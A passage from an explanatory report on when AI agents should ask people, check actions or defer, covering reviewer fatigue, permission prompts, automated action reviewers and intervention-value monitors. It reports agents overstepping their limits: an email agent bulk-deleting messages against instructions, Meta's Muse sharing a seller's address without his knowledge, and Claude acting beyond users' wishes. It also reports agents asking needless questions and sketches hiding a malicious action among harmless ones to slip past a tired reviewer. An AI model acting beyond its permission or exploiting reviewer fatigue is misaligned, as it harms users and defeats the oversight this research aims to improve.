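A fall in odds differs from a fall in the chance of success. If Claude Sonnet 4 would otherwise complete an airline task 80% of the time (odds of 4 to 1), one state-changing mismatch lowers its chance of success to about 14%, while one read-only mismatch lowers it only to about 76%. State-changing steps made up just 14–18% of all steps.

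The contrast comes partly from how success is measured. A τ-Bench run is scored largely on whether the database ends up as it should, so an extra refund fails the task almost by definition, while an extra search doesn't change the database. Counting mismatched actions also doesn't show what caused the mismatches. If an agent looks up the right booking but misreads its conditions, there is no read-only mismatch, and the error appears only when the agent cancels the flight. Reading mistakes may therefore cause many of the failures at state-changing steps.

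The result is still a good guide to where a check will help, because a misreading does no outside harm until the agent acts on it. The safeguard that Cuadron and colleagues built asks the user to confirm each state-changing action, which interrupts about one turn in six. It also reminds the agent of the relevant rules before each of these actions and clears old material from its working record. Together, the three measures raised Qwen3-Thinking's success rate by a relative 28% on airline tasks and 11% on retail tasks. These figures do not show how much of the gain came from the confirmations. The users were also simulated, and real users would have less patience with the interruptions.

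Many tasks also don't require confirming every change. When a project keeps old versions of its files, the agent can undo an edit in seconds. A payment deserves much more care, even though both actions change state. The agent can read freely, make reversible changes with periodic checks, and save its questions for actions that are hard or impossible to undo.

The best time for a check is just before an action that cannot be undone. Suppose ten unchecked steps lead up to a payment, each with a 1% chance of an error that would send the money to the wrong account. The chance of at least one error is 9.6%, so with $5,000 at stake the expected loss is $478. A reliable $5 check just before the payment removes that risk, but the same check just afterwards can only detect the loss. If the payment step itself also has a 1% chance of error, that adds $50 of expected loss, so it is worth spending $10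 to ask a person who can prevent that error.

Software can also delay an irreversible action so that it can still be cancelled, for example by holding an email in a queue until the final check has passed. *Cordon* (2026) distinguishes local changes, which a system can roll back, from outside effects such as messages and network requests, which it has to delay, audit or compensate for. The *Atomix* system of Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) holds back irreversible actions until the work they belong to is complete. If the work fails, the system discards the held actions and tries to reverse the others.

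This protection covers only the actions that someone has correctly labelled as irreversible. It also doesn't work when the agent needs the result of an action to continue. For example, a booking agent can't hold back a request to an airline if its next step depends on the reply.

### The option value of waiting

Economists have a general argument for delaying irreversible decisions. A developer who leaves a valley alone this year can still build there next year, but nobody can restore the valley once it is built on. Arrow and Fisher (1974) showed in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* that uncertainty about environmental damage can justify restricting the activity that causes it. Claude Henry developed the same idea that year in *Investment Decisions under Uncertainty*.

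Suppose an agent finds an old folder. Deleting it permanently would save $200 in storage fees, but there is a 10% chance that it holds the only copy of data worth $1,000. The expected loss from deletion is $100, so a simple comparison favours deleting the folder now over keeping it for good, by $100.

Now suppose a colleague who knows what the folder contains will reply tomorrow. If the agent waits, it can delete the folder in the 90% of cases where the data is worthless and keep it otherwise. Waiting is therefore worth 0.9 × $200, or $180. The extra $80 is the option value of waiting.

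Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general formula. If X is the later benefit of going ahead and Y the later benefit of holding back, then

option value = E[max(X, Y)] − max(E[X], E[Y]).

The first term is the average result of choosing after learning the truth, and the second is the result of choosing now on the basis of averages. The first can never be smaller, because a person who learns the truth can ignore it and make the same choice. Even someone who doesn't mind risk and cares only about average results should therefore be willing to pay up to $80 to wait for the colleague's reply.

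Fisher stresses that the option to postpone a decision has value only because the decision-maker expects to learn more by waiting. If nobody knows what is in the folder and nobody is going to look, the agent will face the same choice tomorrow, with the same $100 at stake. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, likewise concludes that delay gains nothing when ignorance cannot be resolved. An agent that pauses before a risky action without asking, searching or testing anything only loses time.

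Reversibility removes most of the reason to wait. Suppose the agent could delete the folder now and restore it for $15 if tomorrow's reply showed that the data mattered. It would save $200 in 90% of cases and lose $15 in the rest, for an average gain of $178.50. Waiting for the reply is worth $180 if the delay is free. If keeping the folder for another day costs even $2, deleting it now is better.

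The argument also works best for all-or-nothing choices. When an agent can commit a little now and more later, such as by sending a mailing to 50 customers before the other 5,000, the first commitment may provide information the agent needs, which holding back completely would delay.

### When waiting is irreversible too

Waiting can close off options, just as acting can. If an agent waits for permission to buy a ticket, someone else may take the last seat. The OECD gives the example of climate policy, where the risk of irreversible warming is a reason to act early, while the risk of committing money that can't be recovered is a reason to wait.

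Suppose an agent is deciding when to buy a non-refundable $300 ticket for a traveller who is 90% likely to make the trip and will confirm tomorrow. If the fare is sure to stay the same, waiting lowers the expected cost to $270, because the agent won't buy a ticket if the trip falls through. But if there is a 40% chance that the fare will double overnight, the expected cost of waiting is $378, and the agent should buy now. Buying now and waiting have the same expected cost when the chance of the fare doubling is about 11%.

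Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When to Commit and When to Defer*, study decisions in which information improves while options expire. They separate the options that are about to close from those that will still be open at the next stage. For the second group, they compare the expected benefit of choosing with better information against the largest possible loss from waiting. If the benefit is at least as large, the agent can leave those options for later and consider only the closing ones now. If it is smaller, the test is inconclusive, and the agent has to compare particular options, because acting early on some of the lasting ones may be best.

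The rule only determines what the agent has to decide now. Letting an expiring opportunity lapse is also a decision, and sometimes the right one. If a fare ends at noon and a choice of hotels is available all week, a booking agent should decide on the fare first, even if it decides not to buy.

The researchers tested the idea by training programs to restock a simulated shop. A cheap supplier stopped taking orders before an updated sales forecast arrived, while a more expensive one stayed open. Programs that postponed all orders from the expensive supplier until after the update earned more than programs that could order from either supplier at any time. The unrestricted programs could have made the same choices, so the advantage came from a simpler learning problem.

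The result changed when late orders carried a surcharge. Once the surcharge rose above about 0.54 per unit, the best plan was sometimes to order from the expensive supplier before the forecast arrived. Programs that always postponed those orders eventually did worse than the unrestricted ones. These experiments used stock orders with known deadlines and prices, whereas a language-model agent often has to estimate when an offer will end. It can misjudge that, just as the Replit agent misjudged whether a backup would work.

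When an agent needs a person's answer, the deadline affects both whether and when it should ask. If a fare expires at noon and the traveller usually takes two hours to reply, a question sent at 11:30 probably won't be answered in time. The agent should ask by ten, then do reversible work, such as comparing hotels, until the answer comes.

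## What a person's attention costs and how to spend it

So far we have treated the asking cost c and the helper's accuracy h as constants. In practice both depend on how many questions the person gets and when they arrive. An agent that asks too often can raise c and lower h.

### What one question costs

A person who gets a question spends time answering it, then more time getting back into their own work. The agent may sit idle until the reply comes. Each request can also make the person answer the next one less carefully.

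Suppose a person's time is worth $1 a minute. Answering an agent's question takes two minutes, returning to their own work takes ten, and the delay to the agent's task costs $3. The question then costs $15, of which answering is only $2. In the flight example, where a wrong cancellation cost $400, counting the full $15 instead of $2 lowers the action threshold from 0.995 to about 0.963.

Ten minutes is plausible for office work. In a 2007 field study, Shamsi Iqbal and Eric Horvitz found that after an email or message alert, people spent nearly ten minutes on average away from their task, then another ten to fifteen before they returned to focused work. Someone already watching the agent would lose much less time. Interruptions can also be stressful. In a 2008 experiment by Gloria Mark and colleagues, people who were interrupted finished their work faster but reported more stress and frustration.

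Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) had earlier treated interruption as a problem of expected utility. Its example was LookOut, a program that read a user's email and offered to schedule meetings. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted a meeting scheduled, then did nothing if the probability was low, asked if it was in between, and went ahead if it was high. The more disruptive a question is, the narrower the range of probabilities in which asking is best. LookOut also learned how long its user took to read messages of different lengths, and waited about that long before offering help.

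### When reviewers stop looking

Coding agents often ask for approval to run a command, not for information. Suppose the reviewer catches a share q of the agent's wrong actions, corrects them, and never blocks a right one. The chance of a right step is then h = p + q(1 − p), and the gain from asking, before its cost, is

q(1 − p)(W + L).

If the agent is 95% sure and a mistake would lose $1,000, asking a reviewer who catches every mistake saves $50 on average. If the reviewer approves everything, asking saves nothing and still takes up their time.

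Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of how often people block dangerous commands from Claude Code, the company's coding agent. During sessions with 1,053 paid professional testers, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked it only 13.6% of the time. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. In the $1,000 example, a review would save $8.50 at the early rate and $2.50 at the later one, so a question that costs $5 would be worth asking early in the session but not late.

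These figures also give a rough estimate of how much each prompt reduces a reviewer's chance of catching mistakes in later ones. If the catch rate fell evenly, each prompt lowered it by about 0.24 percentage points. For a reviewer with 50 prompts still to come, each with a 1% chance of a $10,000 mistake, one extra prompt would then add $12 of expected loss, six times the $2 cost of answering it.

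The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than real users. Anthropic also published the results to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automatic check. But even with a catch rate several times higher, people would fall far short of the perfect helper that many of the earlier calculations assume.

High approval rates are weaker evidence of inattention, because most permission prompts are harmless and a careful reviewer would also approve nearly all of them. Claude Code users approve 97% of prompts, and Anthropic suggests that many users are clicking without reading. But an automated reviewer for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, does not get tired and approves around 99% of requests (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*).

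Tracking the same reviewers over time is more informative. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by agents. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and their line-by-line comments fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code fell in the same projects over the same period, and the agents' code changes did not get smaller. The reviewers may have learned, correctly, that the agents' code was usually good, but fewer comments would still make it easier to miss the exceptions.

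### How asking more can reduce safety

Suppose an agent takes 100 actions a day. Twenty are risky, with a 10% chance of error each, and 80 are routine, with a 0.1% chance each. A reviewer who sees only the risky actions catches 90% of their errors, but one who has to review all 100 actions catches 50%. If the agent asks only about the risky actions, an average of 0.28 errors a day get through, including those in the unreviewed routine actions. If it asks about everything, 1.04 get through, nearly four times as many.

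Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this effect with 125 actions by coding agents, chosen to be hard to judge. A language model scored each action's risk, and actions that scored above a cutoff went to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer made no mistakes up to a certain number of requests. After that, its reliability fell by two percentage points with each additional request, down to a minimum of 20%.

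| Requests before the reviewer tires | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if all are sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it, so the simulation shows only that sending everything can be harmful if people tire in roughly this way. The failure rates are high because the set of actions was deliberately difficult and the risk score was weak.

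Reviewers may also disagree about what is dangerous. Turan had a language model label the same 125 actions in three roles. It called 87 of them safe as a pragmatic reviewer but only 45 as a cautious one. So the helper's accuracy h depends on whose judgment counts as right, as well as on fatigue.

An attacker could exploit a reviewer's fatigue by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In the simulation, a system that sent 88% of routine actions for review let the malicious one through 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. A system that sent 26% let none through until there were about 100 harmless actions.

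### How people supervise agents in practice

Experienced users tend to move from approving each action to stepping in when something goes wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer Claude Code users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of the agent's turns to about 9%. Interrupting works only if the user notices the problem in time, so it is better suited to reversible edits than to payments.

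People also approve fewer individual actions when the work is complex. On the simplest tasks that customers gave Claude through Anthropic's programming interface, 87% of the agent's actions had some human involvement, compared with 67% on complex tasks. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. Another possible explanation is that experienced users take on more of the complex tasks.

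Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation. Anthropic cautions that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments.

Some of the agents' questions are unnecessary. *Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is told to ship the draft addressed to Sam and asks which draft the user means, although there is only one. Several small models asked for clarification on 82–93% of requests this clear. In four of the five model families studied, the model's internal activity indicated that it had registered the request as unambiguous. Better detection of ambiguity would therefore not have prevented these questions, and adding an instruction to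 the prompt increased the burden on a simulated supervisor.

Software can take over most routine approvals. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative count from OpenAI's own use of Codex. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent needs no permission. The other 720 would each have interrupted a person under manual approval, but the automated reviewer approved 713 and rejected 7. After those seven rejections, the agent found a safer alternative in four cases and asked the user in three.

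That count measures how many interruptions the reviewer saved, but not how many dangerous actions it approved. In tests with artificial cases, the reviewer missed about 10% of actions that went beyond what the user wanted. In the experiment with paid testers, Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the check missed, so using both would have blocked 89.6%. A person adds more by concentrating on a few high-stakes decisions, and Anthropic still recommends that people review major changes to live systems themselves.

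### Spending a fixed number of answers

Suppose one person can answer B questions today. Their answers do the most good on the questions where the expected gain from asking, (h − p)(W + L), is largest. In the next table, the person can answer three questions and is right 99% of the time.

| Decision | Agent's confidence | Loss from a mistake | Gain from asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay a supplier | 97% | $5,000 | $100 |
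| Cancel a flight | 85% | $400 | $56 |
| Delete an old folder | 95% | $1,000 | $40 |
| Choose a hotel | 60% | $50 | $19.50 |
| Answer a customer | 90% | $200 | $18 |
| File a tax return | 99% | $10,000 | $0 |

The agent should ask about the supplier, the flight and the folder, for a total gain of $196. If it asked about the three decisions it was least sure of, it would gain only $93.50. If it asked about the three with the highest stakes, it would gain $140, because one of those is the tax return, which the person is no more likely than the agent to get right.

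The last answer goes to the folder, where it is worth $40. A new question should replace the folder question only if asking it would gain more than $40. An answer therefore effectively costs $40, even if giving it takes two minutes. At that price, the threshold for a $1,000 decision is 0.99 − 40/1,000, or 0.95.

A second agent with the same six decisions would raise the price to $56, because the three answers would go to the two supplier payments and one of the flights. The threshold for deleting a folder would fall to 0.934. With three agents, all three answers would go to supplier payments, the price would be $100 and the threshold would be 0.89. An agent that is 94% sure about the folder should therefore ask if it is the only agent, but go ahead if it shares the person with other agents. A longer task with more decisions of the same kind would also raise the price and lower the threshold.

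Larger stakes can instead raise the confidence needed to act, but only if they grow more for some decisions than for others. If every loss in the table doubled, every gain from asking would also double, so the price would rise to $80 and the folder's threshold would stay at 0.95. If the price had stayed at $40, the threshold would have risen to 0.97. Now suppose a longer task has twice as many of these decisions, each with twice as much at stake. The price is then $112, and the folder's threshold falls to 0.934. When the number of answers is fixed, a longer task can therefore require less confidence before acting, even though each mistake costs more.

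An organisation can raise the limit on answers by paying for more of the person's time. A fourth answer, for the hotel, would add $19.50, so the organisation should buy it if it costs less than that. With three agents, a fourth answer would be worth $56, which could justify a second reviewer.

The table also assumes that the agent sees all its questions at once. If they come up one at a time, it has to save some of the person's answers for later. Suppose one answer is left and there is a 50% chance that a supplier payment will come up later. Saving the answer is worth $50 on average, so the agent should not use it on the folder but could use it on the flight. Ranking questions separately also gives the wrong order when one answer settles several steps, or when steps have value only together, as in the earlier tasks with a single prize.

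It is hard to know in advance how many answers a person can give carefully. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that review can become reflexive well before any visible failure. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests watching for reviews that get shorter while approval rates stay the same, or that take no longer when the agent's work becomes more complex. Its remedies include moving people between tasks.

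### When reviewing only some actions is best

Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, give a simple model of how many actions a person should review. Let a be the share of actions that nobody reviews, c the cost of a review, and g the expected harm from one unreviewed action when nearly all the others are reviewed. Unreviewed errors can spread through other unreviewed actions, so the harm from each rises with a, at a rate β. The average cost per action is

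T(a) = c(1 − a) + ga(1 + βa).

If β is zero, the person should review everything when g is greater than c and nothing when it is smaller. If errors spread and g is below c, the lowest cost is at

a = (c − g)/(2βg),

or at no review at all if this exceeds 1. Suppose a review costs $1, the expected harm is 30 cents and β is 1.5. The best policy leaves 78% of actions unreviewed. If the harm is 80 cents, it leaves only 8%.

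Finding the exact optimum saves little in both cases. With 30 cents of harm, the best policy costs about 73 cents per action, compared with 75 cents for no review and $1 for full review. With 80 cents of harm, it costs 99 cents, compared with $1 for full review.

In the model, all actions are equally risky, which removes the most common reason to review only some of them. Suppose errors do not spread and the average harm is again 30 cents, but one action in ten has an expected harm of $2.10 and the rest 10 cents each. Reviewing only the risky tenth costs 19 cents per action, compared with 30 cents for no review. Partial review is then the best choice, if the agent can tell which actions are risky.

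The model also assumes that a review removes all the harm and always costs the same. If errors do not spread and an unreviewed action has an expected harm of $2, the best policy under these assumptions is to review every action at $1 each. But a reviewer who catches 13.6% of mistakes would prevent only about 27 cents of that harm, which is less than the review costs. If reviewers catch a smaller share of mistakes as the number of reviews grows, reviewing only some actions can be best even when errors do not spread.

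The formula does not include task length. With 80% of actions unreviewed, it gives the same cost per action for a 10-step task as for a 1,000-step one, whether the reviews are spread out or all at the end. The earlier rework calculations show that this spacing matters a great deal when steps build on one another. Darapaneni and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has estimated the model's parameters, so its percentages are not a basis for a real review policy.

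### Which steps to check first

The *Sherlock* system of Ro and colleagues chooses which steps of a workflow to check when there is money for only a few checks. Based on experiments with deliberately introduced faults, it gives priority to the last step, then the first, then the middle steps that combine the most earlier results. With the same number of checks, this order gave more accurate final answers than spacing the checks evenly or placing them at random.

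*Sherlock* also chooses among several ways of checking, such as asking a larger model for a critique or having two models debate. Some checks cost up to 53 times as much as the step they examined. The more expensive ones were not always more accurate, and some made the answer worse. Across three sets of reasoning, mathematics and coding problems, the full system raised accuracy by an average of 18.3% compared with no checking.

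*Sherlock* avoids idle time by continuing with later steps while a check runs, and goes back if the check substantially changes the result. On the coding problems, this cut the average time to a fully checked answer by 48.7%. An agent that keeps working while it waits for a person may have to redo more work, because the reply can take hours.

*Sherlock* used only language models as checkers, and its problems involved no risk of outside harm. In a task that includes a payment, the most valuable check may be the one just before the payment, wherever that falls. The case for checking the first step carries over more easily to human checkers, because a misunderstood request can affect every later step and the person who made the request usually knows what they meant.

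### Batching questions and asking at the start

An agent can save a person's attention by asking its questions together. At the earlier costs, five separate questions cost $10 in time to answer them and $50 in time to return to other work. Asking them together cuts the second cost to $10, saving $40. Batching is worthwhile if the delay and any work based on wrong guesses cost less than that. It does not suit a question with a close deadline.

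Asking at the start makes better use of a person's attention, because one answer can guide many steps. Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests. People may read plans more carefully, or plans may contain more to disagree with. Rejecting a plan redirects the work before the agent starts it.

Huang (2026) argues in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* that approving each operation in a series is not the same as approving their combined result. A record could list 47 approvals without showing what they produced together. Huang points to programming tools that ask users to approve the desired end state before the agent writes any code.

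An early answer helps only if the agent keeps to it. Huang describes how Summer Yue, a researcher at Meta, told an email agent to suggest deletions but take no action until told to. The agent's memory system dropped the instruction, and the agent began deleting messages in bulk. An agent also cannot ask at the start about problems it has not yet met, so it should save some of the day's questions for later.

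### Standing permissions and the Muse keyboard sale

A standing permission lets an agent take a whole class of actions without asking again. Frequent requests encourage people to make these permissions too broad. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created standing rules for shell commands. Many of the rules allowed anything run through Python or a similar program, which in practice means almost any command. Trębacz and colleagues found the same habit among a sizable minority of Codex users at OpenAI. An agent that asks too readily can therefore end up with fewer checks than one that asks only about serious risks.

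In September 2026 Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, let Meta's personal agent, Muse, sell a keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace. According to the Los Angeles Times' *He let Meta’s AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026), Muse agreed to a deal and gave the buyer Robb's home address without his knowledge. NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap* describes screenshots showing that the buyer arrived at about 9:15 pm, received an automatic reply that Robb was there, and left at 9:38.

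Robb had chosen "always allow" when he first gave Muse access to his Marketplace profile, which contained his pickup address. He believed Muse would still check with him before accepting an offer or sharing the address. Mint reports that Meta denied any breach of its privacy controls and promised to make the permission prompt clearer. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) had reported at the launch that users could limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period of time. Meta's executives also said they didn't want to send so many requests that people approved them by reflex.

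A broad permission can look worthwhile overall while part of it does more harm than good. Suppose a seller lets an agent answer 50 messages about an item without checking with them first. At $2 a check, this saves $100, and the mistakes the seller would have caught cost $5 in total on average. Letting the agent also arrange three pickups saves another $6, but if each has a 5% chance of an avoidable mistake that costs $500, the expected loss is $75. The combined permission still gains $26, so the seller might be content with it, but permission to answer messages alone would gain $95.

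Software can also misjudge the scope of consent. In a test described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an automatic check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that the company examined, the check had detected the danger but mistaken something the user had said or approved earlier for consent.

According to Meta's *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026), purchases need approval every time, while users can decide how long most other permissions last. The purchase rule would not have protected Robb, because he was selling and his address went out in a chat message. He later told Muse to check with him before agreeing to any pickup, so it can still handle routine messages on its own but must ask before sending a stranger to his home.

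## Why a high risk of failure does not always justify stepping in

A person who can answer only a few questions should choose those whose answers would change the outcome most. Many monitoring systems request help whenever an agent looks likely to fail. These policies often lead to help at different moments, because a run that will probably fail may be easy to save or already impossible to save.

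### Risk and intervention value

Suppose two booking agents are each 80% likely to fail at a task worth $100. One has to book a hotel near one of five company offices, but doesn't know which one and is about to guess. The other has cancelled a traveller's old flight and is looking for a seat on a day when nearly every flight is full. Asking the traveller a question costs $10.

Asking about the hotel raises the chance of success from 20% to 95%, because the traveller knows which office it is. That increase is worth $75, or $65 after the $10 cost of asking. Asking about the flight loses $10, because the flight is full and the traveller cannot change that.

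Intervention value is the expected utility if someone steps in now, minus the expected utility if the agent continues. It is $65 for the hotel and −$10 for the flight, although both agents have the same risk of failure. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) call this difference the intervention advantage in *Calibration Is Not Control*. They point out that a risk score describes only what happens if the agent continues, not what happens if someone steps in.

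Quitting is a third option. If continuing the search for a seat would cost another $30 in fees and computing but bring in $20 on average, the agent should give up.

### When a risk threshold is enough

Intervention value is the gain from asking derived earlier, now written in terms of f, the risk of failure if the agent continues. For a task worth V, a chance of success with help of h and an asking cost of c, it is

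V(h − (1 − f)) − c.

If help is equally good in every case, only the risk of failure, f, varies, and the intervention value rises with it. If a task is worth $100, asking a question costs $10 and the helper succeeds 95% of the time, the agent should ask whenever f is above 15%.

A single risk threshold is optimal when the value of intervening rises with risk, or at least changes from negative to positive only once as risk increases. Lin and colleagues note that Chow's rule meets this condition because declining to answer has a fixed payoff, however likely the classifier is to be wrong.

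The condition can fail if the helper struggles with the same tasks as the agent. Suppose the helper's chance of failing is the square of the agent's, so the helper fails 1% of the time when the agent fails 10%, and 81% when the agent fails 90%. Asking the helper then gains $15 at a 50% risk of failure but loses about $5 at both 5% and 95%. The agent should ask only when its risk is between 11% and 89%.

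Even two thresholds do not help when runs with the same risk need different actions. Suppose half of the runs with an 80% risk resemble the hotel booking and half resemble the flight search, and the only available helper is a specialist who charges $50. Compared with never calling the specialist, calling every time loses $12.50 per run on average, while calling only for the hotel runs gains $12.50. But a monitor that uses only the risk score cannot distinguish the hotel runs from the flight runs.

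Better calibration would not fix this, because it changes the probability assigned to a group of runs, perhaps from 70% to 80%, without distinguishing between the runs in that group.

### Training a monitor on the results of help

Ordinary logs do not show intervention values because they record only what followed the chosen action. To measure these values, Zhang and colleagues had two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, attempt the household tasks in ALFWorld. They then returned each run to a chosen point and tried three actions from there: letting the agent continue, handing over to an expert planner built into the simulation, and quitting.

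A success scored 1, a failure scored −1 and quitting scored 0, with small deductions for each step and for handing over. The researchers judged each monitor by its regret, the average utility lost compared with the best of the three actions.

They then trained monitors to predict different things from the same 26 features of the run so far. The monitors in the first five rows below also shared a learning method and the same kind of rule for turning a prediction into an action. The last column comes from a separate test with decision points spread throughout each run.

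| What the monitor learned to predict | Regret in the main test | Regret at points throughout the run |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the agent fails if it continues | 0.513 | 0.295 |
| Utility of continuing | 0.451 | 0.245 |
| Whether the expert succeeds | 0.124 | 0.081 |
| Intervention value | 0.152 | 0.148 |
| Utility of handing over | 0.094 | 0.098 |
| Utility of continuing and of handing over, separately | 0.069 | 0.095 |

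Training on the utility of handing over, instead of on failure, cut regret from 0.51 to 0.09. Intervention value did slightly worse when used as a single score because it cannot identify when quitting is best. If continuing and handing over are equally hopeless, intervention value is zero, even though quitting is better than either.

The monitors trained to predict failure did badly because they grouped runs that needed opposite treatment. Among runs with a failure score above 0.7, handing over was best in 46% and quitting in 48%. In a related test, recalibrating the agent's confidence cut its calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006 but left regret at 0.318.

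The expert planner was an unusually good helper, so Zhang and colleagues also tried a more realistic one, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, on 300 new tasks. A monitor that reacted to predicted failure handed over 48% of tasks, and 37% of all tasks succeeded. A monitor trained on the results of each action handed over 35%, and 45% of all tasks succeeded. Handing over every task gave a 40% success rate, presumably because the small models could finish some tasks on which GPT-5.4 failed.

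The better monitor still averaged a utility of only 0.02, compared with −0.01 for quitting every task after one step. Under this scoring, the small agents were hardly worth running, even with well-chosen help. The experiment also does not show how much of the improvement came from better handovers and how much from quitting the right tasks.

Regret fell only slightly on two sets of reasoning questions, from 0.423 to 0.394 on GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and from 0.436 to 0.417 on HotpotQA, where the difference could be due to chance. The only help available on either set was having the same model work out its answer again, which may be too weak for the choice of when to use it to matter much.

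To test this explanation, the researchers recalculated the results as if help always gave the right answer. The advantage over a failure-based monitor grew from 0.028 to 0.127 on GSM8K but only from 0.043 to 0.052 on HotpotQA. With a perfect helper, intervention value rises with the risk of failure, so knowing the true risk would be enough to decide whether to step in. The remaining advantage must come from estimating and using that risk better.

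This kind of training needs an environment that researchers can replay. Trying a second action from each point roughly doubled the time it took to collect the data, although in one test, running only a quarter of the extra trials kept 92% of the benefit. A company can replay a simulated kitchen or a copy of a database, but not real payments.

### Runs rescued and runs spoiled

Help can also ruin a run that was going well. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, give a simple condition for when it does more good than harm on average. Let f now be the share of tasks that fail without help, r the share of those failures that help rescues, and d the share of successes that it spoils. Help changes the success rate by

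fr − (1 − f)d.

This is positive when fr is greater than d − fd. Moving the last term to the left gives f(r + d) > d, so helping improves the success rate only if

f > d/(r + d).

In a pilot on 50 household tasks, the agent Qwen-3-8B failed about 89% of the time. Interventions rescued 12% of its failures and spoiled 56% of its successes, so the threshold failure rate above which stepping in helps was 0.56/0.68, or 82%. The agent's failure rate was higher than that, so stepping in should help. Out of 1,000 tasks at these rates, it would rescue about 107 of the 893 failures and spoil about 60 of the 107 successes, for a net gain of about 47 successes.

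If a better agent failed only half the time and responded to the same interventions in the same way, they would rescue 60 tasks and spoil 280, lowering its success rate by 22 percentage points.

When all three rates come from the same tasks, the condition is always correct because it is just arithmetic. It is useful in practice for predicting from a small pilot whether intervening will raise success on later tasks. The prediction was correct here, as the best intervention raised success from 5.8% to 8.6% on the full set of 202 tasks. The pilot's rates are rough, though, because an agent that succeeds 11% of the time has only five or six successes in 50 tasks from which to estimate how often intervening turns a success into a failure.

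Vasudev and colleagues trained a small language model as a critic to predict whether an agent's run would fail. When it predicted failure, the system intervened by either undoing the agent's last action and letting it try again, or leaving the action in place and adding a warning. In one run the agent immediately gave the right answer, "Gweilo", to a question about a Cantonese slang term. After three interventions, it replied in Chinese characters instead, which counted as wrong.

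The critic predicted failure well, ranking examples from failing runs above those from successful ones 94% of the time. Even so, it lowered the success rate of one agent, MiniMax-M2.1, from 64% to 38% on HotpotQA. The agent kept abandoning its work and starting again, and the share of runs that ended without any answer rose from 3% to 46%.

Accurate prediction was not enough because the help was poor. If help comes only after an alarm, f becomes the share of runs with alarms that would have failed without help. At the pilot's rates, more than 82% of alarms would have to be correct for the help to improve results overall, and even with perfect alarms it would rescue only 12% of failures. On HotpotQA, Vasudev and colleagues estimated that perfect prediction would add 4 to 8 percentage points, depending on the agent.

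Running the task twice and keeping the better result would add 7 to 11 points. But this works only if someone can tell which result is better and the agent can safely repeat the task, which rules out most work involving payments.

These runs also show that r and d partly measure luck. Without any help, a second run of Qwen-3-8B succeeded on about a quarter of the HotpotQA tasks where another run had failed. Some of the runs counted as rescued or spoiled would therefore have changed outcome anyway. These chance changes should roughly cancel in the net result because they go in opposite directions, but they inflate both rates.

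A person who knows which office the traveller is visiting gives the agent a missing fact, whereas the critic mostly told it to think again. People may therefore rescue more runs and spoil fewer, unless they answer carelessly. An organisation that wants to use this condition should measure both rates with the helper it plans to use.

### Learning to defer

Some systems learn during training when to hand a decision to an expert. This approach, called learning to defer, takes into account how well the expert would do on each case. The best rule for deferring is the one derived earlier, which compares the expert's advantage with the downside of asking.

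Obvious ways of training such a system can fail. Lin and colleagues cite 2020 work by Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag, who showed that some common confidence-based training objectives do not lead to the best rule for deferring, even with unlimited data. Mozannar and Sontag solved this by treating "defer" as one more answer the system could choose.

The early methods treated each decision separately. An agent partway through a task can also continue and hand over later, so it faces a stopping problem. At each step, it compares the value of handing over now with the expected value of taking one more step and then choosing again.

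Suppose a clerk can complete any booking for $10 and each completed booking is worth $100. The agent can complete half of the bookings and will fail at the rest, but it cannot tell which ones it can complete until it has taken one step. Handing each booking to the clerk at the start is worth $90.

If the first step does no damage, waiting is worth more than handing over at the start. The agent completes the easy bookings for $100 each and hands over the hard ones for $90 each, an average of $95. But if the first step cancels a flight, the clerk may be able to rescue only 80% of the hard bookings. Each hard booking is then worth $70 and the average falls to $85, so the agent should hand over at the start. Waiting is better only if the clerk can still rescue more than 90% of the hard bookings.

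Helping early preserves more options, but waiting gives more evidence about whether the agent needs help. Which is better also depends on how good the agent is. If it can complete nine bookings in ten, those alone bring in an average of $90, so waiting is at least as good as handing over to the clerk at the start, even if the clerk can't rescue any of the others.

*Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty*, first released in 2021, was an early attempt to solve this problem for automated treatment decisions. Its method, Sequential Learning-to-Defer (SLTD), estimates how a patient's condition will develop under different treatments. It defers when the probability that deferring now is better than waiting another step exceeds a chosen threshold, with a penalty for deferring included in the comparison.

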